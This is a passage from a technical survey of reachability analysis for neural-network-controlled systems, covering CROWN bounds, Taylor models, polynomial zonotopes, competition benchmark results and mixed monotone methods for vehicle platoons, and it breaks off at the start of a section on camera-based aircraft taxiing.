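### Bounding the network's commands

Two of the four tools in the competition, CROWN-Reach and immrax, use CROWN to bound the network's output, a method Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. The bounds are linear functions of the network's input, so they preserve part of the relationship between the drone's state and the network's command.

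A ReLU is the easiest neuron to explain. Let z be its input and y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose z lies between l and u. If this range does not cross zero, the neuron is already linear. If l is negative and u positive, the graph has a corner, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the corner with a slope α that the tool can set.

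CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the layer before, where CROWN repeats the replacement, until only the input x remains:

A₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂.

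CROWN computes the limits l and u for each neuron with the same backward calculation, starting at that neuron. It never splits into cases, so it avoids the 2³⁰⁰ patterns that make exact methods slow.

The earlier example, x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x and x in [−1, 1], shows what this achieves in a closed loop. The true next set is [−0.5, 0.5]. Two ReLUs can represent the controller exactly, as N(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

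| Method | Bounds on N(x) | Range of N(x) | Computed next set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain limits | −0.5 and 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| CROWN with α = 0 | −0.25x ± 0.25 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |
| CROWN with α = 1 | −0.75x ± 0.25 | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

With α = 1, the computed range of the network's output is twice as wide as the true range, but the computed set of next states for the closed loop is exact. The best slope for the network alone is therefore not always the best for the loop. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically, and CROWN-Reach uses both CROWN and α-CROWN.

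The same procedure applies to the quadrotor's neurons, which are sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the input interval is entirely positive, the curve bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and the line between its end points lies below it. If the interval is entirely negative, the two lines swap roles. If it contains zero, CROWN usually draws a line from each end point tangent to the curve on the other side of zero. A sigmoid always needs this approximation, whereas a ReLU needs it only if the sign of its input is uncertain.

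### Enclosing the motion

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach enclose the motion over the next 0.1 seconds with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval:

x(t) = p(s, t) + e, with every component of s in [−1, 1] and e in an interval I.

The variables s mark where the drone started within the initial set. For example, an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4 becomes 0.4s₃, and an upward speed between −0.4 and 0.4 becomes 0.4s₆. While the drone stays level, its equations reduce to a constant vertical acceleration u₁/m, where u₁ is the thrust beyond what hovering requires and m = 1.4 is the mass. The altitude in the first period is then

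h(t) = 0.4s₃ + 0.4s₆t + u₁t²/2.8.

The bounds on the network give u₁ as a linear function of s plus an error. An error of 0.1 in u₁ changes the altitude by only 0.0004 by the end of the period, but it changes the climb rate by 0.007, which continues to affect the altitude in later periods.

Once the drone tilts, its equations contain sines and cosines of the angles, which the tool replaces with short polynomials. The polynomial 1 − a²/2 differs from cos a by at most a⁴/24, which is 0.0026 for angles up to 0.5 radians. To find p, the tool starts from a constant guess, substitutes it into the equations of motion and integrates over time. It repeats this with each result to improve accuracy. It then tries an error interval I. If integrating the equations over all motions within p + I gives only motions within p + I, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true motion also lies there. If not,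 the tool enlarges the interval or shortens the time step.

The set at the end of each period is the starting set for the next. State and command are both functions of the same s, so the polynomial records how they depend on each other. The error interval does not record this dependence, and the errors from all 50 periods add up.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

CORA, the third tool that attempted the quadrotor, describes sets with polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_q, called generators:

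{ c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : every β in [−1, 1] }.

A box is a zonotope whose generators each point along one axis. A computer can apply a linear map to a zonotope by just multiplying the centre and the generators by the matrix. The result is exact, so a rotating square stays a square of the same size and the wrapping effect does not arise.

Neurons add error because they are not linear. When a ReLU's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its graph fits between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), and the width of this band becomes a new generator. The quadrotor's network has 192 hidden neurons, so 50 control periods could add up to 9,600 generators. Tools therefore periodically merge the least important generators into a box, which keeps the calculation fast but enlarges the computed set.

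A polynomial zonotope may also contain powers and products of the coefficients. The points (α, α²) with α in [−1, 1], for example, form a curved line that no ordinary zonotope can describe. In Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, the general form is

{ c + Σᵢ (product of powers of α₁, …, α_p)·Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ : every α and β in [−1, 1] }.

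The α terms record dependencies between the state and the command, because the same α can appear in both. If x = α and u = −0.5α, their sum is exactly 0.5α. The β terms hold the errors. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are exact, so only functions such as sines and sigmoids require an approximation. Polynomial zonotopes closely resemble Taylor models, but their error terms can point in any direction, whereas a Taylor model collects its errors in a box.

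### The results, and the price of splitting

Sasaki and colleagues ran all tools on the same 64-core server. CORA verified the quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could not verify the benchmark, but it succeeded in 10 seconds when each position and velocity started between −0.004 and 0.004, a range 100 times narrower than the benchmark's.

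The order changes from one benchmark to the next. The table adds a two-link pendulum and the cart with a rotating weight, each with four state variables. Dutta and colleagues had also analysed the cart, but here the analysis covers 20 seconds.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 1,024 pieces, 3,466 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | 225 pieces, 67 s | 72 pieces, 825 s |
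| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9 s | 12 pieces, 3 s | 240 pieces, 66 s |

CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's initial set into 8 parts along each of the three position coordinates and 2 parts along one velocity, and left the other two velocities whole, which gave 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces. If all six uncertain coordinates had needed 8 parts, there would have been 8⁶ = 262,144 pieces, and the analysis would have taken about ten days at the same rate. If the angles and rotation rates had also been uncertain and needed 8 parts each, there would have been 8¹², or almost 70 billion. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that need cutting. The benchmark has twelve states, but it is much easier than that number suggests because its initial set extends in only six dimensions.

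Covering the full initial set with boxes of the size JuliaReach could handle would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs. At 10 seconds each, the runs would take over 300,000 years if done one after another. JuliaReach might also have handled slightly larger boxes, but even boxes ten times wider would still require a million runs.

JuliaReach probably needed such a small set because its settings kept only first-order terms in the starting state, so any curvature went into the error interval. The error from curvature grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so making the set 100 times narrower cuts that error to about one ten-thousandth. Higher-order terms avoid this error without splitting the set, and their number grows far more slowly with the number of variables than the number of pieces would. A polynomial of degree three has up to 84 terms in six variables and 455 in twelve.

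The pieces are independent, so a tool can analyse them in parallel. But adding processors only divides the time by a fixed factor, while each extra dimension multiplies the work.

### Tighter sets in 2026

A tool that computes tighter sets needs fewer pieces. Xie and Alanwar changed only the polynomial that approximates a sigmoid or similar function, replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials. A Taylor polynomial is very accurate near the point it is built around, but a set may extend far from that point. The sigmoid becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs between −π and π. For a neuron whose input ranges from −4 to 4, adding terms makes the approximation worse. Chebyshev polynomials spread their accuracy over the whole interval and keep improving with more terms.

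| Degree of the polynomial | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, Taylor | 0.82 | 2.1 | 700 |
| Largest error, Chebyshev | 0.031 | 0.0018 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid's value always lies between 0 and 1, so even the Taylor polynomial of degree 4 gives almost no information about the neuron's output at the ends of that range.

The gain in a closed loop was much smaller. On the ARCH benchmark with the cart and sigmoid neurons, both kinds of polynomial gave the same sets to eight digits, because the competition's initial set is tiny. Xie and Alanwar then widened that set. With polynomials of degree 4, the Taylor version completed the analysis up to 76 times the original width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. On a damped oscillator, the Taylor version had to split the initial set into two pieces where the Chebyshev version needed no split, and into four where the Chebyshev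 version needed three. Xie and Alanwar did not test the quadrotor. They attribute the remaining limit to re-boxing of error terms at each step, which neither kind of polynomial can fix.

The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, which a hybrid zonotope can represent exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses these sets to analyze ReLU networks. Some coefficients of a hybrid zonotope can only be −1 or 1, and these switches let one set include both pieces. Each additional switch can double the number of combinations, so the user can limit the number of switches. To stay within the limit, the method replaces the graphs of some ReLUs with triangles that enclose them. It chooses among the ReLUs whose input could be negative or positive by scoring each one by the area of its triangle, |l|·u/2, where l and u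 are the lower and upper bounds on the input. With no limit, the reachable set is exact for a system in which a recurrent network also models the plant. The proof does not cover any difference between that network and the real machine.

In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) enclose each neuron's graph with quadratic curves instead of straight lines. They fit the curves to sample points, then prove that each holds over the neuron's entire input range. More curves give a tighter enclosure but require more computation. So far the method bounds a network's output in a single pass, and using it in a control loop would require a further step.

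### Problems that still resist

CartPole, an upright pole on a moving cart, has only four state variables but remains difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. The analysis covers 10 seconds, or 500 control periods, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. If each period inflated the set by 1%, it would grow by a factor of 1.6 after 50 periods and 145 after 500. A good controller counteracts this growth by pulling the states together. The target is also strict, since the cart's position and the pole's angle start anywhere within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on.

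Only CORA reported a proof, and it had to shrink the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. That run took 227 seconds. Covering the full set with boxes of this size would take 3⁴ = 81 runs, or about five hours if the boxes further from the centre were no harder to verify.

Another way to stop excess accumulating is to give up certainty. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, a tool that took part that year. GoTube builds a tube around the system's possible runs by solving optimisation problems, and does not carry excess from one step to the next. Its developers name CartPole as a case where this helps. The tube contains all runs only with a confidence that the user chooses, so "verified" is a weaker claim for GoTube than for the other tools.

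The spacecraft docking benchmark has remained unsolved in 2026 as well. Its plant is linear with four state variables, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares, so the safe set has curved borders and most tools cannot compare it directly with their computed sets. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear safety condition for the failure. The individual results suggest that the computed sets also grew too large. CORA's set grew out of control over time, although simulated runs seemed stable. JuliaReach proved the benchmark with the same safety condition after halving the range of initial velocities.

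The original range of initial velocities is hard to verify because its highest speed is almost at the limit. At the closest starting point, 99 metres from the target, the spacecraft's speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. The highest initial speed is 0.396, which leaves a margin of less than 2%, so a small excess in the computed set is enough to break the proof. Halving the velocities lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198, less than half the limit.

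None of the networks in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. They have at most 12 inputs and at most nine outputs, one for each VerticalCAS advisory. Tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. But difficulty depends on more than the number of neurons. In a benchmark with a car-like vehicle, the network has 500 neurons in a single layer, and three tools verified the benchmark in 7 to 11 seconds each.

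Tools improved mostly in speed between 2025 and 2026. The competition reused its twelve benchmarks, and returning tools proved essentially the same ones as before. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes after its developers rewrote the underlying software.

### What "verified" covers

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, and two tools may model the same benchmark differently. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and the pendulum's angle must lie between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this. immrax cannot yet represent a command that stays constant between updates, so it models the network as reacting continuously. The property is false under that assumption, because a simulated run from a corner of the initial set enters the permitted range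 too late.

Both verdicts are correct for the system each tool analysed. A real controller runs on a computer that samples its sensors, so the sampled version is usually closer to reality, but a proof for one sampling rate does not cover another. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already noted this discrepancy and another in a benchmark on controlling a rigid body's orientation. For the rigid-body benchmark, the 2026 results table marks immrax's outcome as falsified, while the accompanying text describes it as a successful verification.

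Other simplifications are easier to miss. JuliaReach models the small error in the car-like vehicle's acceleration as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during the run. Xie and Alanwar analyse a formula that advances the plant from one time step to the next, so their proofs leave out the formula's own small error and the plant's behaviour between steps. They explain how to include both using existing methods.

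The tools also differ in the evidence behind a "falsified" result. CROWN-Reach relies on a simulated run that violates the requirement. CORA and JuliaReach enclose such a run in a computed set, which rules out numerical errors in the simulation as the cause of the violation.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding errors can affect proofs too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives simple examples. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since in double precision 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that performs many additions in parallel may change their order from one run to the next.

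Szász and colleagues prove that a verification tool can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up and still be wrong about a deployed network. This rounding protects the tool's own calculations, but the limits apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, and the machine runs a slightly different function. The researchers built image-classifying networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their answers accordingly. All the verifiers they tested accepted networks that misbehaved once deployed.

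These networks were designed to deceive. In an ordinary network, a single-precision operation has a relative error of less than one part in ten million, which is tiny compared with an altitude band 0.12 wide, so a proof with some margin would probably still hold. But small errors can break properties that seem obvious. For example, the SoftSign activation function never decreases in exact arithmetic but does in single precision. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which gives this example, therefore examines tools that check the network's actual program code. It reports that earlier attempts of this kind did not scale well to large networks.

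A mistake in the verification tool itself is another possibility. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, point out that nobody had formally verified any reachability tool based on zonotopes. Proving such optimised code correct would be extremely expensive, so they check its results instead, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for the differential dynamic logic that Teuber and colleagues applied to aircraft. A fast, unverified tool first computes a set of states S and an envelope of permitted commands. KeYmaera X then has to confirm three facts about a single control period:

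1. From every state in S, every permitted command leads to a state in S at the end of the period.
2. The system stays safe throughout the period.
3. All permitted commands are within the limits of the actuators.

Together they imply safety for any number of periods. The hardest part is showing that one zonotope lies inside another, because the prover's general method for such questions is too slow in high dimensions. An ordinary numerical solver searches instead for a witness, a list of numbers from which the inclusion follows by simple arithmetic. The proof doesn't depend on the solver being reliable, because KeYmaera X would reject a wrong witness. The result covers every controller that stays within the envelope, but it doesn't establish whether a particular neural network does so.

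On the network side, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks inside Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant, so that the program that runs and the proof use the same definition. This matters because engineers normally convert a trained network into another file format before verifying it, and the conversion can change its behaviour. TorchLean treats bounds from an external CROWN tool as claims to check against that definition, and it can represent rounding explicitly. The proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors.

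A machine-checked proof of the quadrotor benchmark would have to combine the network and the plant, passing a set between them 50 times. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses how to verify such combined systems inside general theorem provers.

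## Platoons of vehicles: keeping the cost down as the number of states grows

In a platoon, each vehicle follows the one ahead in a line. If the vehicles move in a plane, each adds four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, so fifty vehicles have 200. The methods used for the quadrotor's twelve variables would be hard to use here, because a degree-three polynomial in 200 variables can have 1.4 million terms, and halving the initial set along every variable would produce 2²⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10⁶⁰. Mixed monotone reachability, the approach Coogan proposed in the 2021 lecture, stores only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Fifty vehicles need 400 numbers, and a single simulation computes how they change over time.

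### Simulating the limits of a box

Take a system with two state variables and a disturbance w that may vary between −0.1 and 0.1:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Without the disturbance, the state spirals towards zero. Suppose both variables start between −1 and 1. Let l₁ and u₁ be the lower and upper limits of x₁, and l₂ and u₂ those of x₂.

To find out how fast l₁ has to move, it is enough to look at the states on that side of the box, where x₁ = l₁. There x₁ changes at the rate −l₁ − x₂ + w. This rate is lowest when x₂ is as large as possible and w as small as possible, so the lower limit of x₁ depends on the upper limit of x₂. The same reasoning for the other three sides gives

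dl₁/dt = −l₁ − u₂ − 0.1
du₁/dt = −u₁ − l₂ + 0.1
dl₂/dt = l₁ − l₂
du₂/dt = u₁ − u₂

At the start, dl₁/dt = 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the lower limit of x₁ begins to fall from −1 at 0.1 per second. These four equations form the embedding system, which has twice as many state variables as the original but no unknown disturbance. An ordinary simulation from (−1, 1, −1, 1) therefore gives a box for every later time.

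| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range of x₁ | ±1 | ±0.564 | ±0.241 | ±0.080 | ±0.072 |
| Range in the computed box | ±1 | ±1.072 | ±1.125 | ±1.275 | ±1.525 |

The box always contains the true set, but the wrapping effect again makes it 16 times too wide after five seconds. The equation for u₁ uses the lower limit of x₂ at every moment, although a state in that corner of the box soon rotates out of it.

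### Why one run covers all the others

Suppose a run of the original system is about to leave the box through the side x₁ = l₁. At that moment, x₂ and w are within their limits, so dx₁/dt is at least dl₁/dt, and x₁ cannot fall below l₁. A comparison theorem for differential equations makes this argument rigorous, including when the two rates are equal.

For the general case, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start from a decomposition function. For a system dx/dt = f(x, w), this is a function d(x, x̂, w, ŵ) with three properties:

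1. If x̂ = x and ŵ = w, then d equals f(x, w).
2. Its component dᵢ never decreases when w increases, or when any component of x other than xᵢ increases.
3. It never increases when x̂ or ŵ increases.

The function thus separates influences that push a variable up from influences that push it down, which is where the name "mixed monotone" comes from. In the example, d₁ = −x₁ − x̂₂ + w. If l and u contain all lower and upper limits of the state, and w₋ and w₊ are those of the disturbance, the embedding system is

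dl/dt = d(l, u, w₋, w₊)
du/dt = d(u, l, w₊, w₋)

Bounds on a neural network often lack these properties, so Jafarpour and colleagues extended the method to inclusion functions. An inclusion function takes a box and returns lower and upper bounds on f over that box, which need not be tight. The proof treats a single state as a box of width zero, with the state as both its lower and upper limit. Every run of the original system is then also a run of the tightest possible embedding system. That system preserves containment, so a box that contains the starting state continues to contain the state throughout the run. Looser inclusion functions produce larger boxes that still contain it.

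There are several ways to construct an inclusion function. A natural inclusion function replaces each elementary operation in a formula, such as a sum or a sine, by its interval version. A Jacobian-based one bounds the slopes of f over the box and extrapolates from a single point, for example a corner. Jafarpour and colleagues compared them on two formulas, with x₁ and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1:

| | (x₁ + x₂)² | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ |
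|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [0, 0.04] | [−0.18, 0.22] |
| Natural | [0, 0.04] | [−0.22, 0.22] |
| Jacobian-based, from a corner | [−0.12, 0.16] | [−0.18, 0.22] |

Neither version is always better, but both are sound, so a tool can compute both and keep the tighter limit each time. This gives the exact range for the two formulas here. The natural version took about 2 microseconds and the other about 62.

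### Putting the network into the loop

CROWN provides the inclusion function for the controller. Its bounds are linear, so they reach their extremes at corners of the box. To minimize the lower bound, for instance, one sets each variable with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each variable with a negative coefficient to its upper limit.

The harder question is how to combine these bounds with the plant. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the choice with a linear plant and a linear controller:

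dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

A box with x₁ between −a and a and x₂ between −b and b is called invariant if no run can leave it, which is the case if the motion on every side points inwards or along the side. On the left and right sides, this condition requires a to be at least b/2. On the top side, where x₂ = b, it requires the highest value of dx₂/dt to be zero or negative, and this value depends on how the analysis treats the controller.

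| Treatment of the controller | Highest dx₂/dt on the top side | Box is invariant if |
|---|---|---|
| Range of u over the whole box | 4a + b | never |
| Range of u on the top side only | 4a − 5b | a ≤ 1.25b |
| Formula for u inserted into the plant | 2a − 5b | a ≤ 2.5b |

The first treatment allows the controller to push upwards at the top of the box as strongly as it would at the bottom. The second, which Jafarpour and colleagues call interconnection, uses only commands that the controller gives on the top side. It still bounds the plant's term x₁ and the controller's term −3x₁ separately, so they contribute a + 3a = 4a. The third, called interaction, adds the two terms before bounding them, which gives −2x₁ and contributes only 2a.

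For a real network, the interaction method replaces an exact formula with CROWN's two linear functions. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for linear plants its boxes are never larger than those of the interconnection method. For nonlinear plants, the interaction method also needs bounds on the plant's slopes, which loosen as the box grows. On a model of a bicycle steered by a network with 200 neurons, it was more accurate at first but later lost its advantage. A tool can run both methods and keep the tighter limits.

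Analyzing the network usually takes the most computation in each step. For a network with k layers of M neurons, CROWN's computation grows in proportion to k²M³, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies it by eight. The tool can call CROWN once per time step and evaluate the resulting linear functions on every side of the box, or it can call CROWN separately for each state variable. With ReLU networks, separate calls give boxes at least as tight, but a system with 200 state variables would need 200 calls per step.

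### Fifty vehicles in 2.4 seconds

Jafarpour and colleagues measured how run time grows as a platoon increases from 1 to 50 vehicles. In each direction, a vehicle's acceleration is its command, smoothly limited to at most 5, plus a disturbance of at most 0.001. A network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs steers the leader. It was trained to imitate an optimisation-based controller that drives towards the origin around a circular obstacle. Every other vehicle uses a conventional control law that aims for a point 0.5 units behind the vehicle ahead and matches its velocity. At the start, each position coordinate is known to within an interval 0.05 wide, and the velocities are known exactly. The analysis covers 1.5 seconds in 120 time steps.

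The comparison included JuliaReach and POLAR, another tool based on Taylor models. Run times are in seconds.

| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

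JuliaReach was the fastest tool for a single vehicle but could not complete the analysis for 20 vehicles with any settings. Going from 20 to 50 vehicles multiplies the number of state variables by 2.5. The run time grew by a factor of 2.4 for the interconnection method, 4.8 for the interaction method and 13 for POLAR, so growth was roughly linear for interconnection and nearly cubic for POLAR. The interaction method is slower because it bounds the slope of every equation with respect to every state variable, which means 40,000 slopes for 200 variables, but its boxes were visibly tighter.

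POLAR and JuliaReach had a slightly easier problem, since their models left out the disturbance and the limit on acceleration. But they compute more detailed sets than boxes, and the experiment did not measure how much tighter those sets would be.

The platoon also suits the method well. Only the leader has a network, so CROWN needs the same amount of computation however many vehicles follow. If each of fifty vehicles had its own network, every step would need fifty CROWN analyses. Each follower responds only to the vehicle directly ahead, which keeps its equations short. Jafarpour and colleagues report run times and the size of the boxes, but no check that the vehicles keep a safe distance from one another.

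To be useful on the road, an analysis of the next 1.5 seconds has to finish well within that time. The interconnection method, running as ordinary Python code on a desktop processor, took about 1 second for 20 vehicles but too long for 50.

### How the excess grows with time

The short horizon matters because the excess in a box can grow exponentially. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a limit on it. Let E₀ be the largest distance between a run's starting state and the limits of the initial box. At time t, the distance between the run and the limits of the computed box is at most

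eᶜᵗ · E₀ + (eᶜᵗ − 1)/c · (k₁E_N + k₂E_w)

Here E_N is the largest error in the bounds on the network's output, E_w is the size of the disturbance, and k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the plant responds to each. The number c is the contraction rate of the embedding system. The effect of the initial uncertainty dies out if c is negative, but if c is 1 per second, it may grow by a factor of 4.5 in 1.5 seconds and 22,000 in 10 seconds.

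The rate c describes the embedding system and can be worse than the real system's rate. In the two-variable example, differences between runs of the real system shrink at a rate of 1 per second, but c is 0. The formula then becomes E₀ + k₂E_w·t, and the computed box indeed never shrinks.

The exact value of c is hard to compute for a loop with a large network. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler upper bound: the rate of the plant alone, plus the product of the plant's sensitivity to commands and the steepest slope of the network's bounds. This product is never negative, so the upper bound is never lower than the rate of the plant alone, even when the controller stabilizes the plant.

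On competition benchmarks from 2022, the interval method verified an adaptive cruise control over a 5-second horizon in 0.4 seconds of computing. It also proved that the cart with a rotating weight reaches its goal, and it succeeded on a spacecraft docking task from four chosen initial sets. Jafarpour and colleagues could not verify the remaining benchmarks, which they attribute to long horizons and the build-up of excess. One alternative is to find an invariant box, as in the example above, because its guarantee has no time limit. Researchers have trained platoon controllers for this purpose.

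### Splitting only where the box grows

Splitting reduces E₀, and smaller boxes also give tighter bounds on the network. Harapanahalli and colleagues split during the analysis instead of only at the start. For each box and each control period, their algorithm does the following:

1. It simulates the embedding system for a fraction of the period, for example a tenth, and measures how much the box has grown.
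2. It extrapolates this growth to the end of the period.
3. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, it goes back to the start of the period and cuts the box in half along every variable. Otherwise it completes the simulation.

The small boxes can reuse the network bounds of the larger box they came from, so the algorithm can make more cuts without more calls to CROWN. The user sets one limit on how many times the algorithm may cut a box and another on how many levels of cuts get their own network bounds.

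They tested the algorithm on a vehicle with four state variables over 1.25 seconds, with two levels of cuts, or up to 256 boxes. The volume is that of the smallest box around the final set.

| Network bounds computed for | Splitting | Run time (seconds) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level of cuts | at the start | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| First level of cuts | adaptive | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| Both levels | at the start | 4.27 | 0.80 |
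| Both levels | adaptive | 3.33 | 0.79 |

Adaptive splitting reduced the time by 14 to 22%, with equal or better accuracy. Recomputing the network bounds for the smaller boxes more than halved the volume but roughly doubled the time.

Graphics processors make splitting faster because they can analyse many boxes at once. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) describes a tool built for this on JAX, a numerical computing framework for Python. The user writes the equations of motion as an ordinary program, and the tool replaces each operation with its interval version, builds the embedding system and compiles it. For the bicycle model, one box took 0.018 seconds on a graphics processor and 1,296 boxes took 0.2 seconds. The group's earlier tool took 56 seconds for the same 1,296 on an ordinary processor.

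These boxes came from splitting the range of each of four variables into six pieces. Splitting the range of each of the platoon's 200 variables just once would produce 2^200 pieces, far too many to compute, so splitting cannot tighten the boxes in the case where the method scales best.

The numerical results are also not fully guaranteed. The theorems describe the exact solution of the embedding system, but the experiments approximate it in small time steps, and the 2024 version of immrax does not bound rounding errors.

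### Slanted sides

A box is loose partly because its sides must align with the axes. Extra state variables can add slanted sides. For the cart with a rotating weight, Jafarpour and colleagues added x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as variables with their own limits. These limits cut the corners off the rectangle in the x₁–x₂ plane, making it an octagon.

The system with two variables shows why this helps. With no disturbance, dx₁/dt = −r − x₂ on the side x₁ = r. In a square, x₂ can be as low as −r on that side, so the limit cannot move inwards. In a regular octagon, x₂ goes no lower than −0.41r there, so the limit can shrink at a rate of 0.59 per second, compared with 1 per second for the true set.

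The number of extra variables grows only with the number of slanted directions, but someone has to choose useful directions, and the analysis takes longer. The proof for the cart took 5.6 seconds, compared with 0.14 for POLAR and 0.69 for JuliaReach. With only four state variables, the tools that track dependencies are faster.

### Linear systems and moving sides

For linear systems, much better sets take little computation. If dx/dt = Ax, the effects of two changes to the starting state add up, so one simulation from the centre of the initial set, plus one for each direction in which the set extends, determines the reachable set exactly. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, recall that n + 1 simulations are enough for n state variables. If only three variables are uncertain at the start, four simulations are enough, however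 many variables the model has.

The calculation can also start from the safety property. To bound a single quantity, such as the temperature at one point of a machine, one can follow the corresponding direction backwards in time with the adjoint equation, dα/dt = −Aᵀα. The product of α and x stays constant along every run, so limits on the initial state directly give limits on the final quantity. Reductions in computation like this one, together with equations in which each variable depends on only a few others, allowed Bak, Tran and Johnson to verify linear systems with up to a billion state variables in 2019.

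All this relies on additivity, which no longer holds when a neural network is in the loop. Even for a single ReLU, the outputs for 1 and −1 add up to 1, while the output for their sum is 0. The effect of a change to the starting state then depends on the starting state, and no fixed number of simulations covers all cases.

Harapanahalli and Coogan carry part of the linear method over to nonlinear systems. They describe the reachable set by a centre c, a matrix α and two lists of limits:

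{ x : y₋ ≤ α(x − c) ≤ y₊ }

Each row of α gives the direction that a pair of opposite sides faces. If α stays the identity matrix, the set is an ordinary box, but here the sides can turn as the system moves, much like Lohner's rotating frame. The centre c follows an ordinary simulation, and α follows the adjoint equation for the linearization of f at c. To first order, this keeps points in the set from moving relative to its sides, so the limits y₋ and y₊ need to widen only for the disturbance and the curvature of f. A single simulation of c, α, y₋ and y₊ together produces the sets.

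The two-variable example has no curvature. After five seconds, the moving set bounds x₁ within ±0.096, while the box bounds it within ±1.275. The true range is ±0.080.

After compilation, the computation took 0.008 seconds to cover slightly more than one full cycle of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables. A version that uses ellipsoids took 18.6 seconds to cover a 10-second horizon for a robot arm with four state variables, because it solves an optimisation problem at each of 1,000 time steps.

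For a platoon with 200 state variables, α alone would have 40,000 entries, whereas a box needs 400 numbers. Neither example includes a neural network. The version with the cancellation assumes that f is twice continuously differentiable, which is true for a smooth plant controlled by sigmoid neurons but not for a loop with ReLUs, because the graph of a ReLU has a corner.

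## An aircraft that taxis by camera: uncertainty from learned perception

The controllers in the previous sections receive the state as a short list of numbers. TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system, receives a camera image instead. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. A proof about the aircraft has to allow for errors in the estimates, which depend on the image.

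### Steering by an estimate

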